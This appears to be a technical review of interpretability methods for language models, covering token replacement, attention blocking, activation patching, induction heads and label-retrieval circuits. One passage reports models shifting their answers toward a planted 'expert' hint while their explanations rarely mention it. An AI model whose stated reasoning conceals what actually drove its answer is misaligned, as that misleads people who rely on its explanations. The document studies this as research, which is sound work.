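A token can change a prediction without supplying any information about what comes next. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show this for the marker that opens a text. They studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the last few. If only exact matches count, the induction circuit they describe gives token m the probability

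p(m) = (c/V + n(m)) / (c + n)

Here n is the number of times the current context has appeared before, n(m) is how often m followed it, V is the vocabulary size, and c reflects how strongly the circuit attends to the opening marker. If V is 4, c is 1, and "red" followed all three earlier occurrences of the context, the probability of "red" is 3.25/4, or about 0.81. Without the marker, c is zero and the probability is 1. The prediction depends on the marker, but the marker is the same in every prompt, so it can't indicate "red" and only makes the prediction less confident.

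Mueller describes a less artificial case in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue lists such as "1, 2, 3,". Some of its internal features respond to commas in number lists and help activate another feature that promotes the next number. Replacing the commas might therefore make "4" less probable. But the commas only help the model detect the list, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model gets the "4" from them.

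### The edited prompt may trigger a different process

Experimenters usually want to learn about the original prompt, but they observe the model on the edited one, which the model may process differently. Earlier results on random text and noise gave some reason to worry about this, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific one. It found two kinds of induction head working in parallel, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies whole words by meaning. Models need the token-level heads to copy nonsense. With those heads disabled, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Replacing a meaningful sentence with random tokens could therefore shift copying from the word-level heads to the token-level heads, so experiments on random sentences may mostly reveal how the token-level heads behave.

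Even the length of the prompt can affect which mechanism a model uses. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random sources, each with its own probabilities for which of ten tokens follows which. Four simple algorithms could account for the models' predictions. Each used the frequencies of either single tokens or pairs, and either estimated the probabilities from the prompt alone or identified which training sources the prompt resembled. Changing only the prompt's length could alter which algorithm dominated, sometimes abruptly. If language models behave similarly, a result from prompts with 20 copies of a sentence may not apply to prompts with five.

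### Several processes can produce the same result

In some cases, no experiment on outputs can identify the process that produced them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one that passes signals along a single chain. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two networks have identical output probabilities, so no number of trials can distinguish them. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

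He and colleagues express this as a minimum cost. Suppose an experimenter wants to establish a claim with an error rate of at most α. The average number of trials is then at least

log(1/α) / D

where D is the information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If outputs can't separate them, D is zero and no number of trials is enough. The researchers also found different mechanisms in ordinary trained networks. All 30 of their small recurrent networks performed a task perfectly, but the smallest set of units that carried the relevant information had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

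For repeated pairs, outputs can separate some explanations but not others. Suppose "C D" recurs in a prompt, with six new random letters after each occurrence. At least three processes would make "D" more probable after "C":

- An induction head copies the "D" that followed the earlier "C".
- A counting process favours "D" because it has appeared often.
- A process that infers the task treats each "C D" as evidence that letters in this text come in alphabetical pairs.

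As with Yan and colleagues' separated pairs, simple counting could explain a rise only up to the token's share of the text, which is about 1/8 here. A small rise is consistent with all three processes.

They make different predictions for this prompt:

C D P Q S T T U S T C D P Q T U D

| Process | Favoured next letter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by an induction head | P | "P" followed "D" both times |
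| Counting | T | "T" has appeared most often |
| Inferring the task | E | each pair is a letter and the next one in the alphabet |
| Copying pairs in reverse | C | "C" came before "D" both times |

The last row is there because of *In-Context Algebra* (2025), which trained transformers on sequences where each token's meaning changed from one sequence to the next. The models learned to copy a result from earlier in the sequence, both when the same two inputs appeared in the same order and when they were reversed. If the answer a model should infer were also the result shown for the reversed pair, the output would not show whether the model had inferred it or copied it.

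"E" could also be probable simply because it often follows "D" in ordinary text. A second prompt can control for this:

K D P G M T T B M T K D P G T B D

"P" still follows "D" twice and "T" still appears four times, but the alphabetical pairs are gone. If "E" is much more probable after the first prompt, the model has used the alphabetical pattern. Several letters might become more probable at once, since Park and colleagues could reproduce their models' predictions almost perfectly with a weighted mixture of the four algorithms.

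Shuffling is a simpler way to separate counts of single tokens from counts of pairs. It keeps every token but breaks up the pairs, so Park and colleagues took a large change in the prediction as a sign that the model was using pairs.

Sometimes, though, "copying" and "inference" describe the same calculation. Suppose each context has its own unknown probabilities for the next token, drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The best possible prediction is then

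(a + n(m)) / (aV + n)

where a sets how much weight to give possibilities that haven't appeared yet. This is D'Angelo and colleagues' formula with c equal to aV. An induction circuit that counts pairs in this way is therefore also making the optimal inference, and no prompt could separate the two descriptions. The formula describes what the model computes, and the circuit describes how.

The same ability can also depend on different components in different models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

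### A test case: questions about cause and effect

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used deletions to argue for a conclusion about mechanism. They studied CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a causal graph (what affects what) and usually gives some probabilities. It might ask whether a treatment makes recovery more likely. Recent models with extended reasoning get more than 90% of these questions right.

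The researchers generated 9,866 new questions and removed different parts of the text:

| What they removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Background conditions, causal graph, or both | accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.2 points in five frontier models |
| The first probability, the second, or all of them | accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing |
| "hard" from "hard-working", in one question | accuracy of gpt-5.2 fell from 100% to about 0% |

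In the last test, the model answered the original question 100 times, and each version with one token deleted 100 times. On an almost identical question, accuracy was only 8%, and deleting any one of several tokens raised it to nearly 100%.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning. They think the models have probably seen CLADDER questions in training and learned superficial patterns that predict the answers.

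Other evidence supports this. Many questions about a treatment's average effect can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% accuracy from features such as the question's length, certain phrases and a few comparisons of its numbers. Four open models that probably had little exposure to CLADDER started at 52 to 64%, and all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Copies of the questions are widespread online, so it is plausible that frontier models have seen them. On CounterBench, a separate set of similar questions, frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing.

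Some of these results support the explanation less than they first appear to. On one type of CLADDER question, about counterfactuals with fixed rules, the random forest scored 48.6% and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. The forest's patterns can't explain GPT-5.5's success, although other patterns might. The forest also scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and the open models scored 59 to 72% there after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples. If frontier models had learned the same patterns, they should have scored above chance too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models don't seem to use the same transferable features. Asking for a one-word answer may have lowered some models' scores, but GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% on CounterBench even with reasoning.

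The deletions alone are less conclusive. Removing the causal graph had little effect, but the models may still have used it when it was there. Without it, they might have recovered the usual graph from the story or assumed a simple one. The 1,200 questions that ask for an overall probability don't need a graph, because the answer can be calculated from the given numbers.

The results without numbers depend on 50% being the right baseline, but Clarke and colleagues' appendix suggests it isn't. In some graphs, X and Y both affect a third variable but not each other, so changing X has no effect on Y whatever the numbers are. A model that reasons correctly about the graph doesn't need the numbers. In other questions, the story is often enough to predict the direction of the effect. Accuracy above 50% could therefore come from sound causal reasoning, general knowledge or patterns learned from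 CLADDER.

A model without the numbers may also guess in a way it wouldn't with them. Accuracy fell further without the numbers than without the graph, so the answers did depend on the numbers to some extent.

The "hard-working" result is the strongest evidence that the model doesn't calculate reliably on that question, since the word doesn't affect the arithmetic. But it doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut, because a model that attempts the right calculation and often makes mistakes could be just as fragile. The test appears to have used gpt-5.2 without extended reasoning, which got 74.9% of this type of question right. With reasoning it got 99.1% right, as one would expect if it attempts the calculation without reasoning but does it badly. The hundred runs show that the result isn't sampling noise, but they all concern one question. If the sampling temperature was close to zero,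 a tiny shift in probability could have produced the whole drop.

A better test would change the causal graph and keep the numbers. Suppose a question gives these recovery rates:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 40% | 30% |
| Share of patients with severe cases | 80% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 70% |

If severity affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, and nothing else does, the comparison has to be made within each severity group, where the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 points. But if the treatment itself makes cases severe, its total effect is to lower that chance by 20 points. Changing the sentence about severity therefore reverses the right answer, while a model that only compares 50% with 70% would answer "no" both times. If a model's answers followed the change over many such pairs, that would rule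 out this shortcut, though not every other one.

### Saying in advance what would count against a claim

Researchers can easily adjust a claim about mechanism after seeing the results, by suggesting a backup process when an expected effect fails to appear or by adding an unexpected token to the account when it turns out to matter. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a testable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which got three of its most useful results from claims that clearly failed, recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a researcher can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

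Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want every paper that makes a causal claim to name its strategy for establishing the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would change if they were false. Only two of the ten papers they read clearly separated such assumptions from measures of how well an explanation performs, and none had a dedicated section on them. They also report finding no such section in a second check of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

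*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why the choice of control matters. When a sentence in the prompt stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, three models became 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The explanations alone can't show whether the models used the sentence when writing their explanations, because a model could use the sentence without mentioning it.

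Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the models' internal states that represented the expert's chosen answer, and edited the states along it. In the strongest case, this changed the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation more than editing along a random direction did. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled data, which held no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. The rule set in advance required this share to be clearly below 50%, so the claim failed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but its edits were unequal in size, which could also explain the result. Eftekharizadeh calls a failed test "not established" because the model could still use the information in a way the test missed.

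Replacement experiments can use the same kind of control. To test whether the pairing of articles with labels matters, a researcher could shuffle the labels among the demonstrations. This keeps every token and breaks only the pairing.

He et al. show that researchers can commit to quite specific predictions. For seven language models, they recorded claims about internal mechanisms and estimated how many interventions each would take to establish. They then established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of the intervention counts fell within the predicted range.

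A researcher who thinks that copying drives the prediction in the letter prompt could commit in advance to a test on 500 versions with different letters. The comparison prompts would contain "P" equally often but never after "D". The researcher might predict that the log-probability of "P" will be at least one nat higher, on average, when "P" has followed "D" earlier in the prompt. If the gain is smaller, the claim has failed for these prompts, even if a different measure chosen afterwards seems to support it.

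## Checking prompt results with interventions inside the model

Several processes can explain the same prompt result, so researchers also intervene inside the model while it runs. This lets them test each step of a proposed mechanism, which they can't do by editing the text.

### How an induction head works

When a prompt result looks like copying, an induction head is usually the first explanation to test. Take the prompt "Window is red Apple is", after which a model is likely to favour "red". The copying takes two attention heads in different layers:

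1. At "red", a head in an earlier layer reads the token directly before it and stores a record that this token was "is".
2. At the final "is", the induction head compares the current token with the records at earlier positions. The record at "red" matches, so "red" gets a large attention weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which makes "red" more probable as the next token.

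The comparison in step 2 uses two lists of numbers, each of length d. The head computes a query q(i) for the position that is reading and a key k(j) for every position it can read. The attention weight is

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / sum over m ≤ i of exp(s(i, m)), with s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A better match between query and key gives a larger weight. In the example, the key at "red" contains the record of "is", and the value there contains the identity of "red", which the head copies.

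What some induction heads attend to also depends on the wider context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* uses a text that mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then returns to the Alamo and breaks off after "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio".

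### Blocking attention

An experimenter can test this explanation by preventing step 1. In "Window is red Apple is", they would set the score s between "red" and the "is" before it to minus infinity in every head, which makes the attention weight zero. No position lies between the two tokens, so "red" has no other way to receive the record. If "red" stays just as probable after the final "is", the model must have another way to predict it.

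Yan and colleagues did this on a larger scale with the random sentences described earlier. They first looked at the attention weights in an example where the adjacent tokens "fif" and "ute" were preserved, and saw that each token attended strongly to the one before it. They then repeated the experiment on adjacent pairs in LLaMA-65B, but blocked every token from attending to the one just before it. Reinforcement fell to about a tenth of its former strength. They concluded that attention to similar tokens isn't enough to produce reinforcement, and that information has to pass from each token to the next.

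This drop is expected if induction heads were responsible, since the block removes the records they need, but it may be too large for that explanation alone. Adjacent pairs normally reached an average probability of about 0.4, so a tenth of that would be about 0.04. Separated pairs reached about 0.2, possibly just because each token kept recurring. If the block had removed only the link between the two tokens, the average should have stayed near 0.2. Either the effect of a token's own repetition also depends on its neighbours, or the block damaged the model more generally.

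General damage is plausible because a model has to combine neighbouring tokens to read almost any text, including words split into several tokens. A useful control would block attention to the token two places back instead. If reinforcement still occurred, losing attention to just any nearby token could not explain the original result.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* gives another reason for caution. It describes a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that makes each token attend to the one before it. When the researchers disabled this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right context. Attention to the previous token therefore does more than supply the record in step 1, and Yan and colleagues'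 block removed all of these functions at once. Their result supports a process that passes information between neighbouring tokens, of which an induction head is one example. They did not identify any particular heads, and they describe their work as a study of the model as a whole.

### Direct and indirect use

Hiding the demonstrations' content words from the final question does little harm, since their information can still arrive through other tokens. To see how much arrives this way, Bai and colleagues also deleted the words from the prompt. These are average accuracies over the six classification datasets:

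| Model | Intact prompt | Content hidden from the question | Content deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 70.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% |

In Llama 7B, hiding the content lowered performance by 2 points and deleting it lowered performance by 20, which suggests that most of the content's contribution is indirect. Deletion also shortens the prompt and leaves "Article:" with little after it, which may explain some of the gap. Blocking attention to the content words from every position would remove their information without changing the text.

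Bai and colleagues think that stopwords, such as punctuation and conjunctions, also pass the information on, as format tokens do. However, the question could always attend to the labels in the demonstrations, so the labels may have passed it on too.

To decide which kinds of token the question uses directly, Bai and colleagues require a test in both directions. A set of tokens H counts as critical to performance if

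accuracy(H) ≫ accuracy(nothing) and accuracy(everything) ≫ accuracy(everything except H)

where the brackets give the parts of the demonstrations that the question can attend to. In Llama 33B, accuracy was 54.6% without demonstrations and 79.2% when the question could attend only to the format tokens and labels. With all the demonstrations visible it was 81.6%, and hiding the format tokens lowered it to 48.9%. The format tokens pass both parts of the test. Content words fail both: accuracy was 47.9% when the question could attend only to them and the labels, and hiding them barely changed it.

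The second condition can fail when other tokens can substitute for the hidden ones. In Gemma 3 4B, format tokens gave 85.6% on three of the datasets, but hiding them still left 81.4%. Stopwords without format tokens gave 80.4%, so they could probably make up for most of their absence. The sign ≫ also has no numerical threshold, so researchers have to judge borderline cases like this one themselves.

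### Fixed and recomputed attention

A token can supply information for a head to copy, or help determine where the head attends. Huang and Chan describe two ways of editing an input that treat these roles differently. With recomputed attention (their "dynamic routing"), the model calculates new attention weights from the edited input. With fixed attention (their "fixed routing"), it reuses the weights from the original input, so the edit mainly changes what the heads copy.

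Suppose the induction head in "Window is red Apple is" gives "red" an attention weight of 0.8, and each unit of weight adds 2 nats to the log-odds of "red". The head then adds 1.6 nats. Replacing the first "is" removes the match, so the weight might fall to 0.1 and the head would add only 0.2 nats. If attention is held at its original values during the replacement, the weight stays at 0.8 and the head still adds 1.6 nats. The first "is" would then seem irrelevant, even though the head needed it to find "red".

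The model always recomputes attention when tokens in the text are randomly replaced, so the results include both roles. An experimenter can estimate how much of a token's effect comes from redirecting attention by also running the same edit with attention held fixed.

### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* explains activation patching, the copying of internal values between runs, with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". To find where the model processes the landmark, the researcher follows these steps:

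1. Choose a prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one value with the saved one, for example the output of one layer at one position.
4. Measure how much the log-probability of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome".
5. Repeat with other layers and positions.

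A large rise means the copied value carries information that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same steps would show where the model represents the prompt's language.

Copying a value from an intact prompt into a damaged one tests whether that value is enough to restore the prediction, while copying from the damaged prompt into the intact one tests whether the prediction depends on it. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the damaged prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back the prediction, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output reflects both words. Copying damaged values into the intact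 prompt shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary.

### What the label tokens store

Gao and Gao used activation patching on their matched prompt pairs to find where a model stores the class of a demonstration's sentence and where it stores the label. The pairs suit this method because every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The same-class swaps had already shown that a sentence's wording hardly matters.

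They then copied only the keys or only the values at the label tokens, for the eight heads in Qwen3-4B that most sharply favour matching labels. The effects are in nats, and negative numbers mean a shift away from the original right answer:

| Difference between the prompts | Full effect | Keys copied | Values copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
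| One sentence replaced with one of the opposite class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels affects the prediction through the attention values, while changing a sentence affects it through the keys. A label token therefore stores both its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. The heads that retrieve the labels resemble induction heads, except that they match on a class instead of an exact token. The eight heads tested here account for only part of each effect, because about ninety contribute.

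Gao and Gao also reproduced the full effect of exchanging the labels by copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer. They explain that this more impressive result is uninformative, because any transformer would produce it, even an untrained one. All the other tokens are identical in the two prompts, so those positions start with the same numbers. If everything they read from the label tokens comes from the exchanged prompt, they must compute exactly what they would compute in that prompt. Only copying part of the information, such as the values in a few layers, can show how the model works.

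### A signal for repeated labels

In the same circuit, retrieval depends on whether any label has appeared twice. Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts like the following, where the final question is a sentence about a steak:

| Sentence | Label in the first prompt | Label in the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The omelet was folded over melted cheese | foo | foo |
| a wonderful, heartfelt film | bar | bar |
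| an absolute joy to read | bar | vex |
| The pancakes were stacked with syrup | foo | baz |

Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 of Qwen3-4B attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Heads in layers 20 to 23 carry the resulting signal to the end of the prompt, where it affects what the retrieval heads attend to. When a label has repeated, the signal directs them to the labels. If no label has repeated, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, which serves as a place for unused attention. In the second prompt's format, one retrieval head put 91% of its attention on that token.

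The signal averaged +18 with repeated labels and −21 without them. Disabling the sixteen heads lowered it from 18 to about zero, which accounts for about half of the difference. Gao and Gao don't know what causes the other half. In a later experiment, disabling the same heads lowered the signal only to 13, so they may account for less than half.

The signal also affects the answer. Gao and Gao disabled the sixteen heads and added the signal to prompts without repeated labels. The right label gained 0.58 nats over the alternative, compared with the unmodified model. When they removed the signal from only the queries of twenty retrieval heads, the gain fell to 0.43 nats. Removing a random direction of the same kind made no difference at twice the dose. So the retrieval heads' queries carry some of the effect, but most of it reaches the answer in ways the experiment didn't identify.

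The evidence is weaker in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Adding the signal also raised the right label's advantage in both models, but disabling their repeat-detecting heads raised it in one and lowered it in the other. Gao and Gao suggest that these heads also carry other information. The experiments therefore establish the full path from a repeated label to the answer only in Qwen.

They also trained very small transformers to see when such a gate develops. In some runs, the right answer for prompts without repeated labels was unpredictable, so retrieving a label was never rewarded on those prompts. A gate developed in all four of these runs that learned the task, and in none of the six runs where retrieval was always rewarded. This suggests that pretrained models have a gate because labels that never repeat are often not worth copying.

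### What replacing one label might do

If this account is right, replacing one label with a random token could change the answer by more than that label's own contribution. This is an inference from Gao and Gao's circuit, which they did not test with random replacement.

If three demonstrations are labelled "foo", "bar" and "foo", replacing the last "foo" removes both an example of that label and the only repetition. The retrieval heads would then attend less to the remaining "foo" as well. If each "foo" adds 0.6 nats when a label repeats and 0.2 when none does, the replacement would lower the total from 1.2 to 0.2, a loss of 1.0 nats, although the replaced label contributed only 0.6. Replacing "bar" would leave the repetition in place.

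Masks that preserve the same number of tokens can still differ in whether they keep a repetition. For example, a mask that preserves both copies of "foo" and a mask that preserves one copy of "foo" and "bar" each keep two labels, but only the first keeps a repetition.

An experimenter could test the inference by adding two demonstrations from an unrelated class. In one version of the prompt, both have the label "vex", so a label still repeats after "foo" is replaced. In the other, their labels are "vex" and "lux", so replacing "foo" removes the last repetition. If replacing "foo" does more harm in the version with "lux", the repeat signal probably contributes to the effect.

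In longer prompts, replacing a label could instead change the answer by less than that label was contributing, because the remaining labels may take over most of its share of attention. One retrieval head in Qwen put a total of 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine.

### Changing one position or many

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found similar redundancy inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used eight simple tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, with five demonstrations per prompt. They took the model's average internal state at one position for one task, copied it into a prompt for a second task, and counted how often the answer fitted the first task.

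Copying the state at the last token of the demonstrations or the first token of the question never worked in any of the 28 layers. Yet a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the state at the last demonstration token. Setting that state to zero in layer 14 left the model's answers correct. Information that a researcher can read from a position may therefore not affect the answer, at least while other positions hold the same information.

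Replacing the model's states at many positions at once could change which task it performed. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the layer 8 states at all the demonstrations' output tokens, 94% of answers in one pair of tasks followed the new task. Replacing only the states at the input tokens had no effect. But the average over all 56 task pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The pairs that transferred well mostly had outputs of a similar form, and adding a full stop to one task's outputs prevented transfer. The results support the view that the model's record of the output format is spread over the demonstrations, but they don't show how it represents tasks in general.

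The failure at single positions is also narrower than the title suggests. Adding noise at the first token of the question lowered accuracy by 53 to 100% in layers up to 14, so one position can be essential even if it can't carry a new task by itself. The copying tests used two positions, neither of which was the last one in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

For random replacement, this is a reason to try replacing the outputs of several demonstrations together, as well as one at a time.

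### Changing the rule but not the words

Random replacement usually removes a token and breaks the pattern it belongs to at the same time. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, separated these effects with patterns of three arbitrary words. In one rule the third word repeats the first, and in the other it repeats the second. Two prompts can then have different rules but the same right answer, as in this illustration:

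| Rule | Example | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third word repeats the first | cup hat cup | dog pen | dog |
| Third word repeats the second | hat cup cup | pen dog | dog |

Wessel used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer word. If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other changes the prediction, the head must carry information about the rule. Wessel also used pairs with the same rule but different answer words to identify the heads that retrieve the word itself.

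In Gemma 2 2B, largely the same attention heads were involved whether the prompt had one example or ten, but their effects were up to eight times as large with ten. Wessel copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. With one example, accuracy on the first rule rose from 17% to 88%. With no examples, it rose from 1% to 56%, and the model answered the same question differently when the copied outputs came from a prompt with the other rule.

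The source prompts contained the same question, so the copied outputs could have included the answer itself. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised accuracy to 67% in the prompts with one example. Source prompts with the same rule but entirely different words provide better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads that carry the rule raised accuracy to 83% whether or not the words matched. Changing the words reduced the effect by about a third in Gemma and about half in Qwen3-4B, so the heads in those models seem to carry some information about the specific words too.

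Wessel's interventions in the prompts without examples often worked, even though they changed only the last position. This doesn't contradict Cheng and Zhang, because those prompts had no examples to compete with the copied rule.

Experimenters can use the same design without access to the model's internals. For instance, changing "cup hat cup" to "hat cup cup" in every example keeps all the words and changes only the rule.

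### What internal methods can miss

An internal intervention needs a replacement value, just as an edited prompt needs a replacement token, and the choice can determine the result. Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were enough to produce the answer by keeping those heads at the final position and replacing the output of all the others with its average over ordinary text. The right label's advantage fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79, but it was about the same when they kept a random set of heads (−0.83) or none (−0.82), so the test couldn't be used to distinguish a good set from a bad one. When they took replacement values from similar prompts and kept a slightly larger set, the chosen heads preserved about 60% of the advantage.

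Even then, a small mistake changed the conclusion. Their first version took each replacement from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. In one test, this made the chosen heads seem to do 0.49 nats better than the whole model, but after the correction they did 0.28 nats worse.

Backup heads can also hide a component's importance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. A head that normally adds 1 nat would then appear to add only 0.3 nats.

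The same guide warns that copying values into the model's run on a damaged prompt can seem to restore the right answer when it has only disrupted the model. The wrong answer usually starts with a high probability in that run, so disruption lowers it and shrinks the difference between the two answers. Measuring each answer's log-probability separately shows whether the right answer became more likely or the wrong one just became less likely.

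Contrasting two prompts also can't detect components that both need. Wessel thinks this may be why copying the identified heads gave 88% accuracy, while ten real examples gave 99%. Some of the missing heads may do the same work for both rules.

The circuits cover few situations. Gao and Gao studied short sentences with two classes and at most twelve demonstrations, mostly in models with three to four billion parameters. Their three main models followed broadly the same steps but used different heads, and the gate was much weaker in Llama, which still produced a label for 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% in Qwen. Researchers can't run these tests on a hosted model that returns only text or probabilities, so a circuit from an open model can only suggest which prompt edits to try.
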